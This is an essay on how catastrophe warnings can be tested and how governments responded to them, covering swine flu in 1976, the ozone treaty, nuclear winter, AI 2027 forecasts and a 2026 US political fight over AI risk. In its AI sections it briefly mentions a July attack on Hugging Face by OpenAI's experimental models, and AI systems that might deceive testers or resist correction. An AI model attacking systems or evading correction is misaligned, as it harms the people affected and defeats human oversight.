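When a predicted catastrophe does not arrive, the outcome among people who were not protected is often the most informative evidence of whether precautions prevented it. In 1976, for example, the United States started a mass vaccination programme against swine flu, but the virus did not spread even among unvaccinated people, so the vaccine could not explain why there was no pandemic.

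Both cases are famous because they are extreme, and a list of famous failures would exaggerate how often warnings are wrong. The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better method in his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, because he did not choose cases by their outcomes. According to an article of the same title in *Resources*, he took 31 controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971 from an earlier researcher's list. He then judged them with a generation of hindsight, looking for clues that could have separated the true warnings from the false ones at the time.

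Hindsight and comparison groups are both unavailable for human extinction. A safeguard that protects the whole species leaves no unprotected group to show what would have happened without it. Evidence therefore has to be gathered before the predicted extinction.

### What people can test before the deadline

Researchers can test a conditional forecast after correcting its assumptions. A 1980 climate model that assumed more emissions than the world went on to produce would project too much warming even if its physics was right. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues allowed for such differences when they checked old projections. The same method works for a warning that people act on, if the warning is conditional. "Unrepaired systems will fail" can still be tested after most owners have repaired theirs, unlike "there will be chaos on 1 January".

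Researchers can also look for precursors, the smaller events that should appear if a larger danger is real. In November 1979 a training tape loaded into a US warning system made it look as if a massive Soviet missile attack was under way. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. For this route to nuclear war,

annual risk = false alarms per year × chance that a false alarm leads to a launch

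Historians can count nuclear false alarms, at least where governments have released the records. If the archives showed hardly any, that would weaken a warning that relies on false alarms being frequent. The chance that a false alarm leads to war is much harder to estimate, and optimists and pessimists can read the same incident differently. Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to treat a Soviet warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm could show either that the safeguards work or that they depended on one man.

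Forecasters can also answer near-term questions on the same subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, with a public record of how well machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets perform. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to extend these methods to distant questions.

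The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest attempt so far to connect the two. Participants first made their own forecasts, then worked in separate online groups of superforecasters and experts. The two sides then met and tried to persuade each other. Many participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. For questions too distant to score, they rewarded people who could predict other participants' answers. The second method gives people a reason to take the question seriously, but it rewards them for knowing what others think rather than for being right about the future.

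The organisers hoped that discussion would bring the superforecasters and experts closer to agreement, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that it didn't. Afterwards, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. If humanity reaches 2100, that will be weak evidence for the superforecasters' figure, because survival is about 1.05 times as likely under their forecast (99%) as under the experts' (94%).

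The near-term AI questions separated the groups much faster. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that AI systems achieved.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

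Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave every outcome at least twice the probability the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. They are not independent, because unexpectedly fast AI progress probably explains all four results. The true factor could be closer to two to four, the range for a single question. Even that would be far stronger evidence for distinguishing between the groups than a century without a catastrophe.

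The experts' accuracy on the abilities of AI systems does not show that they were right about extinction, because a person can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep control. Experts were also less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot of change in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field is moving quickly and less accurate when it is not. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

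Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly. A rule that assumes no change will nearly always do well on such questions, but it will also miss every catastrophe.

Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 after five, ten and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The team then tested how robust this result was by imagining different histories. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. So even after 25 years, a verdict on who forecast better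 could depend on a single event that nearly everyone thought unlikely.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, an almost month-by-month scenario. In the scenario, an American company develops AI that programs better than the best humans in early 2027. That AI speeds up AI research, leading to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, around the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In one, companies and governments race on and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down and people keep control.

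The story in AI 2027 was always unlikely to come true as a whole, because each detail lowers its probability. Its authors also said 2027 was roughly their most likely single year, not their median. Kokotajlo's median was about 2028 and Lifland's was later, but most readers probably remembered the year in the title.

The authors, who work together as the AI Futures Project, have since revised their dates in public several times:

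| Date | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| April 2025 | The scenario has AI that surpasses the best programmers in early 2027 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" is late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | The same median moves to mid-2028 |
| Mid-2026 | Dates move slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 |

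The milestones differ, so the table shows the direction of the change in forecasts more reliably than its size. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as existing when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Replacing the best researchers is a more demanding milestone, so the November forecast moved the forecasters' expectations forward by more than the dates alone suggest.

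Criticism prompted some of the early revisions. In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal examined the code behind the scenario's timeline and objected to several of its assumptions, and the authors accepted some of the points. In the scenario, AI agents were to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025, but the best score at that time was about 75%. In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

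Newspapers reported the later dates as a postponement of doomsday, which could easily have suggested that the warning had collapsed. The forecasters then changed direction. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported that their dates had hardly moved, but that better modelling and evidence had made them somewhat more confident. By November, AI Futures' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%, based mainly on an estimate that AI was already accelerating research at one of the leading companies.

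Forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes, so frequent revision is not in itself a sign of bad forecasting. A forecaster whose dates only slip later, by about a year each year, would deserve more suspicion than one whose dates have moved both ways. Still, the move from 2027 to late 2029 and back within about eighteen months shows how sensitive the dates are to a few months of evidence. Nobody should have treated the original date, or any of its replacements, as precise.

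Each version of the forecast is dated and still available, so it can be graded separately, although critics might object that forecasters who keep revising can never be wrong. The April 2025 scenario gets no credit for the December correction. Defined milestones also make grading easier, but outsiders may disagree about whether a company "would rather lay off all its engineers", because that depends on the company's preferences.

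The November forecast can be tested fairly sharply by the end of 2027. If AI has not surpassed top experts by then, the result will favor a 5% forecast over a 65% forecast by a factor of 0.95 / 0.35, or about 2.7. If it has, the result will favor the 65% forecast by a factor of 13. The forecast has an exception for a substantial, deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments slow AI development before then, scorers will have to work out how far the delay explains a miss, as they did for the year-2000 problem.

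The date of arrival is only part of the warning. An AI that arrived on schedule would support the first half of the scenario but would not show which of the two endings was more likely. The accuracy of the scenario's predictions about programming tests and research speed is evidence about how reliable its account of AI progress is. To learn whether people would lose control, researchers would need other near-term evidence, such as whether AI systems deceive their testers or resist correction, and whether safeguards work as the systems improve.

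## How governments have responded to catastrophe warnings

Governments usually have to respond to a warning before anyone can test it, and the response depends on more than how alarming the warning is. The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s for his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that governments change course when three things coincide: officials recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal, and the political mood or the people in office favour action. Kingdon called this brief period a "policy window". A warning of catastrophe that becomes policy usually passes through four stages, which may overlap:

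1. Attention. Journalists, voters and officials start to treat the danger as urgent. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that such alarm usually fades once people realise what a solution would cost them.
2. A sponsor in office. Someone with the power to spend money, introduce a bill or negotiate a treaty takes up the problem and keeps working on it after the headlines stop.
3. A ready measure. Somebody has already worked out what to do and roughly what it would cost.
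4. Opposition. People who would lose money or freedom try to stop the measure, weaken it or delay it until attention moves on.

If the public stays alarmed for six months and a law takes two years to write and negotiate, alarm alone will not pass that law, but it can pass one that has already been drafted. This is why campaigners often spend years drafting bills while the public is not alarmed, and why governments so often respond to a new danger first by forming a committee.

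Framing a risk as catastrophic mainly helps draw attention to it. It may also attract a political sponsor, but it may harden opposition, and it cannot provide a policy response. Without one, officials, much like readers of a fear appeal that recommends no action, can be alarmed and still not know what to do.

### Swine flu, 1976

Early in 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a strain of influenza that normally infects pigs. Laboratories confirmed 13 cases, one of them fatal, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected about 230 soldiers. Nobody found it spreading outside the base. Scientists worried because it resembled the virus they believed had caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans by the estimates of the time, including some 45,000 soldiers.

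The 1976 swine flu warning was stated with more certainty as it moved up through the US government. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, found in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ran from about 2% to 20%. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, wrote to his superiors of a "strong possibility". David Mathews, the health secretary, then told the government's budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". That figure was the worst case, roughly the 1918 death toll scaled to a population twice as large, and Mathews left out the odds.

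President Gerald Ford sponsored the response, and vaccination was a ready measure. On 24 March, after meeting scientists including the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. Congress approved the money within weeks. Few people opposed the plan at first, perhaps because nobody wanted to be remembered for refusing. The most serious obstacle was that insurers would not cover the vaccine manufacturers, so in August Congress made the federal government liable for injuries instead.

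Vaccination began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December. By then about 43 million people had received the vaccine, the pandemic had not appeared, and doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 430 in all.

Neustadt and Fineberg thought the specialists had been overconfident about theories based on little evidence and had pressed their superiors to do what they considered right without telling them how low the odds were. They also criticised officials for deciding more than they needed to in March. Ford could have ordered the vaccine and postponed the decision to use it until the virus reappeared. At least one member of the government's advisory committee had raised the idea of a stockpile, but nobody wrote down what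 evidence would lead the government to reconsider. The southern hemisphere's winter passed with no sign of the virus, but the programme went ahead.

A low probability did not make the programme foolish. If the chance of a pandemic was 2% and a pandemic would have killed a million Americans, the expected toll was

0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 deaths

At 20% it was 200,000. Either figure would justify making a vaccine that cost $135 million, even if it prevented only some of the deaths. The case for vaccinating people before the virus had spread was weaker, but it had some support from the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, when most of the vaccine arrived too late to help.

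Better information about the odds might not have changed the decision. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that the programme had been politically inevitable, because no government could face voters after a pandemic and explain that a chance of 2% or 5% had seemed too small to act on. Sencer, who lost his job in 1977, still defended the decision in a 2006 article with his former colleague Donald Millar. They wrote that when lives are at stake it is "better to err on the side of overreaction". That principle is reasonable for a single decision, but it leaves out the effect on the next warning, which Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials had neglected. If Ford had announced the 2–20% range and promised to review the plan in September, the programme would have been easier to stop, and stopping it would have looked less like an admission of failure.

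### The ozone layer, 1974–1987

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift up to this layer, break apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone in a repeating cycle:

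Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

After a chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule, a second reaction frees it to destroy another, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands. Molina and Rowland based their warning on laboratory chemistry and calculation, since nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the evidence several times and estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued at about the same rate.

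| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss |
| --- | --- |
| 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2–20% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed this much because chemists kept discovering reactions and remeasuring their speeds. CFC producers argued that governments should wait for firmer evidence. After 1979 each new estimate was lower than the one before, which should have made that argument easier to make.

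The United States first restricted CFCs where they were easiest to replace, in spray cans. These worked almost as well with other propellants, some of them cheaper, or with a simple pump. Many consumers had already stopped buying CFC sprays when the government banned most of them in 1978. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and foam, and DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when the threat of further regulation receded. World production of CFCs started to grow again.

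In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about its cause. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole did not drive the treaty talks, because nobody could yet show that CFCs were responsible. It probably still affected the public mood during the talks.

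By 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that, without controls, ozone loss would cause more than 150 million extra cases of skin cancer and more than 3 million deaths among Americans alive then or born by 2075. Unlike Mathews's figure of a million flu deaths, this was a conditional forecast, and the agency published its assumptions. Industry could also accept the proposed controls. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers who expected new rules at home preferred a treaty that bound their European competitors too.

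Some in the Reagan administration still objected to a treaty. In May 1987 newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested hats, sunglasses and sun cream instead. The resulting ridicule probably helped the treaty's supporters, and Reagan approved a strong negotiating position.

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They signed about two weeks before researchers announced measurements from flights through the ozone hole that strongly implicated chlorine from CFCs. The protocol required a scientific review at least every four years and allowed the parties to tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 wealthy countries brought their deadline forward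 to 1996. A fund paid for poorer countries to switch, and every country eventually joined.

The National Academy's 1984 estimate of ozone loss was too low. By the early 1990s the world had already lost about 5% of its ozone, more than the academy had expected in the long run. The models had left out the reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles that caused the Antarctic hole. An uncertain estimate can be too low as well as too high, and in this case the damage would have grown while people waited for better evidence.

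The UN's 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. A 2009 NASA-led modelling study estimated that, without the Montreal Protocol, the world would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. That estimate assumes CFC production would have grown by 3% a year, but manufacturers might have found substitutes without a treaty. The evidence that chlorine destroys ozone, and that chlorine concentrations fell after the treaty, is much firmer.

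### Nuclear winter, 1983

The theory of nuclear winter is that burning cities would send enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight for months, so that land would cool and crops would fail far from any explosion. Paul Crutzen and John Birks described the danger from smoke in 1982. On 23 December 1983, *Science* published the first detailed study of the smoke's effect on temperature, by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, the astronomer and television presenter.

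Sagan had announced the results about eight weeks earlier in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine that reached more than 20 million homes. A public conference in Washington followed the next day. In the study's main scenario, a war with 5,000 megatons of explosives lowered average land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. An attack on cities with only 100 megatons could be nearly as bad. In a companion paper, a group of biologists wrote that the possibility of human extinction "cannot be excluded". Its first author was Paul Ehrlich, who had also written *The Population Bomb*.

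Sagan and colleagues stated much of the uncertainty in *Science*. They said that their results were necessarily uncertain because their climate model represented only one dimension, altitude, the data were incomplete and nobody could run the experiment. The model had no winds, seasons or geography and treated the planet as all land. The team acknowledged that heat held by the oceans would warm the continents. These caveats were much less prominent in the public campaign, which started before other scientists could read the full paper.

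Newer models gave milder results. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986, the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model with oceans and seasons. Average summer temperatures over northern land fell by roughly 10–15°C, compared with about 30–40°C in the 1983 study. Thompson and Schneider wrote that the apocalyptic conclusions now had "a vanishingly low level of probability", but warned that famine could still kill more people than the explosions. People called the new result "nuclear autumn", which made it sound harmless, although a fall of 10°C in July would destroy harvests across the northern hemisphere.

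Sagan also made a related, testable forecast in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. He warned that smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. Most of it stayed low, and its effects were regional. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes. The fires were a poor model of a burning city, but the error counted against his judgement of how easily smoke reaches the upper atmosphere.

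The effect of nuclear winter warnings on policy is disputed. In February 1985 President Reagan told the *New York Times* that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war could end with no victor because it would ruin the Earth. In 2000 the former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said the nuclear winter findings had been a great stimulus to act. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at around 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000, so the timing fits the claim that the warnings worked.

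The nuclear arms cuts that followed the 1983 warnings of nuclear winter may also have other explanations. Gorbachev needed to cut military spending, the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and a large movement against nuclear weapons was active before 1983. Leaders who want credit for a humane decision also have a reason to remember humane motives. In a 1985 report to Congress, the US Defense Department accepted that severe climate effects were possible but argued that this supported its existing policies, including new weapons and missile defence.

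The terms of the treaties are better evidence of how nuclear winter warnings affected arms control than politicians' memories. Sagan had proposed cutting arsenals below the level that might trigger a nuclear winter, which he put at very roughly 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads. Neither the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles nor the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons was designed around such a threshold, and the 1991 treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. The warnings may have made leaders more eager to negotiate, but the terms they agreed to show little sign of the warnings' influence.

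Scientists still disagree about the risk. Using modern climate models, a group that includes Toon and the climatologist Alan Robock has found that soot heated by the sun could rise into the stratosphere and stay there for years. In 2022 members of this group estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would reach the stratosphere than Robock's group had assumed. The results differ largely because the two groups disagree about how much would burn, how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise.

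*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review by the US National Academies, found large gaps in knowledge at every stage, from the choice of targets to the effects on food and society. It recommended that modelling groups run the same scenarios and compare results. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up a panel of 21 scientists on the effects of nuclear war, and the panel is due to report in 2027. So neither the 1983 predictions of sub-zero summers nor the dismissals that followed 1986 are a good guide to what scientists now think.

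### AI, September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and gave up his shares in the company, which makes it harder to accuse him of advertising its products. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon said that the companies' safety work was inadequate, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

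The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Another colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.

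Coxon gave no odds, while Hubinger gave a figure and said it was a personal estimate, which is better practice. Their time frames also differed. "By the end of the decade" means about 2030, while "within the next decade" runs to 2036. Solender's article merges the two into a single warning that AI could end humanity in the next decade. Coxon's claim was also about what the people building AI believe, and the AI Impacts survey showed that AI researchers disagree widely.

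Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action, mostly Democrats but a handful of Republicans too. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, as saying that Washington "needs to wake up". Anna Paulina Luna, a House Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks".

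One senior Democrat, who spoke to Solender anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who present extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save their staff the work of learning about the subject.

By mid-September Congress had a choice of measures. The main ones, described by Solender, by Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and by Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, were:

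| Sponsors | Proposal |
| --- | --- |
| Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Large developers publish safety frameworks; federal law overrides state laws on AI development for three years |
| Thune (Republican) and Klobuchar (Democrat) | A bill, unpublished in mid-September, that builds on one from the previous Congress |
| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | The Energy Department tests advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control |
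| Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Powerful models must have a "kill switch", and the Department of Homeland Security can order shutdowns |
| Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence |
| Gallego (Democrat) | A Senate committee on AI with the power to summon executives |

Most of these proposals had sponsors from both parties, but the president and the Speaker of the House were opposed. On 14 September President Trump wrote on social media that he was breaking the hoax "That AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he compared it to "the Global Warming Scam" and to the investigation of his links with Russia. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The next day the Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that the industry's fears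 were overstated, that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would hand China the lead.

Trump's post is worse than Hubinger's by the standard that applies to warnings, because Trump gave no odds and allowed for no doubt. Calling the danger a hoax also accuses the people describing it of lying, but Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's admission about his own employer are evidence that they meant what they said. Johnson's word, "overstated", allows for a risk that is real but smaller than the companies claim, and that position can be debated. The China argument is about the disadvantages of slowing down, and it could be right even if the danger is large.

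### What the warnings led to

Two weeks after the "hoax" post, on 29 September, Trump signed an agreement with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check that the controls work, and have a committee of each board read the auditors' reports. The text says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Trump called the agreement "morally binding", so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

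On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its stated task is to coordinate federal efforts so that America keeps its lead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. It is also to consult companies, consumers and religious groups. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) reports that Trump did not say what powers the group would have.

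By November, Trump had moved away from his earlier claim that the only guardrail AI needed was the president, though he did not commit to any rule. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, as long as rules did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

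Congress passed none of the bills. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the pre-election recess until members had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. By 29 September the Senate negotiations were at a standstill, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Roll Call had described the obstacles two weeks earlier. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Republicans wanted industry to take the lead. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican who rejected the word "hoax", suggested that companies should write their own rules first and Congress could put some of them into law. At the end of November Congress still had many proposals and no law, according to Faisal's summary of a *New York Times* report.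 Faisal blames rivalry between committees over who should lead.

A federal law might not tighten regulation. In September 2025, a year before Coxon resigned, California passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would create a national requirement but suspend similar state rules for three years, which is why some AI safety campaigners dislike it.

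The warnings did little to create the next opportunity for AI policy. Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Several Democrats had told Solender that they would make AI a priority if they won. The opportunity depends on whether they still treat it as one when other problems compete for their time.

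It is too early to say what people will learn about the danger itself, but they can check a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sooner than Coxon's. In an essay on 12 September 2026, he worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet", and said the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars "without the necessary guardrails" (quoted in Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). If nothing has happened by September 2027, when that period ends, people will argue about whether the guardrails were the reason.

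### Warnings, incidents and lobbying

Coxon's post was one of several events that could have produced the response. Another was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental models. Residents across the country were fighting data centres, and campaigners had been lobbying for AI laws for years. In polls, most Americans already said they favoured safety rules.

The warnings are the most likely cause of the burst of attention in Congress, because the Hugging Face attack was already weeks old and Solender dates the frenzy from Coxon's post. But Reuters and RTL Today both describe alarm that had been building since the incidents. The attack probably made the warnings easier to believe, as it seems to have done in the August focus groups, and Amodei cited it as a reason to slow down. Nobody can say how Congress would have reacted to the same post if there had been no attack.

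The measures came mostly from earlier work. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their testing bill in 2025, and Thune and Klobuchar were adapting a bill that had already passed a committee. Coxon's post may have helped sponsors win support for these bills. Only Gallego's proposed committee and the pause that Sanders and Casar announced two days after Coxon's post seem to respond directly to the warnings.

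Opposition to data centres had a clearer effect on Congress than warnings of extinction did. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on the electricity costs of AI. Johnson had scheduled a bill on data centres but showed no interest in wider rules. This focus suggests that warnings of extinction were not setting the agenda. Electricity costs affect voters every month, and members of Congress can defend legislation on them without taking a position on superintelligence.

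The White House agreement is the hardest response to explain. Trump went within 15 days from refusing guardrails to signing a text about audits. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for a slower pace or more oversight shortly before his post, and shares were already falling. He rejected those calls at first, with an election less than two months away. Rugaber and colleagues say the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, which have many sources. The terms were also easy for the signatories to meet, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks of internal controls in 2023. The warnings probably affected the timing of the agreement more than its content.

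### Which conditions went with lasting policy

The four warnings differed in how dire they were, and the most dire ones did not produce the most durable policies.

| | Swine flu | Ozone | Nuclear winter | AI, to early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst outcome in the message | A million American deaths in a year | Millions of cancer deaths over a century | Possible human extinction | Human extinction |
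| Sponsor in office | The president | Treaty negotiators, later the president | None for Sagan's threshold | Members of both parties, but not the leaders of the House or the president |
| Ready measure | A vaccine | Substitutes for some uses, cuts in stages | Very deep arms cuts | Several rival bills |
| Opposition | Little at first | Producers, until some changed sides | Defence officials | The White House, the Speaker, disputes over state laws |
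| Way to revise the measure | None agreed in advance | Review every four years | – | Audits, but no legal force |
| Result | Halted after 11 weeks | Treaty still in force | No treaty based on the warning | A voluntary agreement |

The swine flu programme shows that a frightening message can secure a lot of funding quickly when a president backs it and the measure is ready. The programme did not last, partly because the virus never came and partly because officials had treated an uncertain forecast as settled. The ozone treaty started more slowly and addressed a less dramatic threat. Its sponsors could offer a first step that companies could afford, a reason for the largest producers to want a treaty, and a way to strengthen it if the scientific findings got worse. They strengthened it when the findings did get worse.

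A procedure for revising a measure may matter most for risks that nobody can test in time. A government that has promised to review its policy can act on a 5% chance without claiming that it is 50%, and can later tighten or relax the rule without having to admit a scandal. This gives officials less need to exaggerate the warning.

These four cases do not prove that the four conditions cause lasting policy. Four cases are too few to separate the conditions' effects, since even if each condition is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations. Nearly every favourable condition was present at once in the ozone case, so its lasting policy could equally be due to the small number of CFC producers, the shock of the Antarctic ozone hole or the familiarity of skin cancer.

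These cases are also famous, and all except AI have known outcomes. Someone who already knows that the ozone treaty succeeded will look for its virtues and find them. Judgements such as "little opposition" or "ready measure" are easy to adjust until the pattern fits. A fairer test would start from a list of warnings chosen without regard to their outcomes, as Allan Mazur did for controversies about technology. Someone who didn't know the outcomes would then rate the conditions.

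Climate change is a useful check from outside the four cases. Diplomats copied much of the ozone model, with a framework convention in 1992, regular scientific assessments from the IPCC, and a protocol in 1997 that set binding targets for wealthy countries. Global emissions kept rising. The climate treaties had committed sponsors and a way to tighten the rules, but in the 1990s there was no cheap replacement for coal and oil, and the companies and countries that sold them were far richer than the makers of spray cans.

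## The ethics of urgency and calibrated statement

The climate treaties of the 1990s followed the summer of 1988, when heat, drought and forest fires in the United States put the greenhouse effect on magazine covers and television news. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who had warned about rising carbon dioxide for years, was pleased by the attention but uneasy about the coverage. He complained in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, an editorial for the journal *Climatic Change*, that most of it made one hot summer look like proof of a global trend by repeating the claim. He feared that if the next summer was cold and wet, scientists would lose the public's interest and some of their credibility.

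Schneider called the scientist's position a "double ethical bind". Loyalty to the scientific method requires caveats, but most scientists also want to make the world better, which he thought obliged them to admit their values openly and then promote them. To do that they needed media coverage, and a 20-second television spot could reach 50 million Americans but left no time for caveats.

He put it more bluntly to *Discover* magazine in 1989. To capture the public's imagination, he said, scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios" and "make little mention of any doubts". He thought no formula could resolve the bind, so each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest". He added, "I hope that means being both."

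### The quotation and its critics

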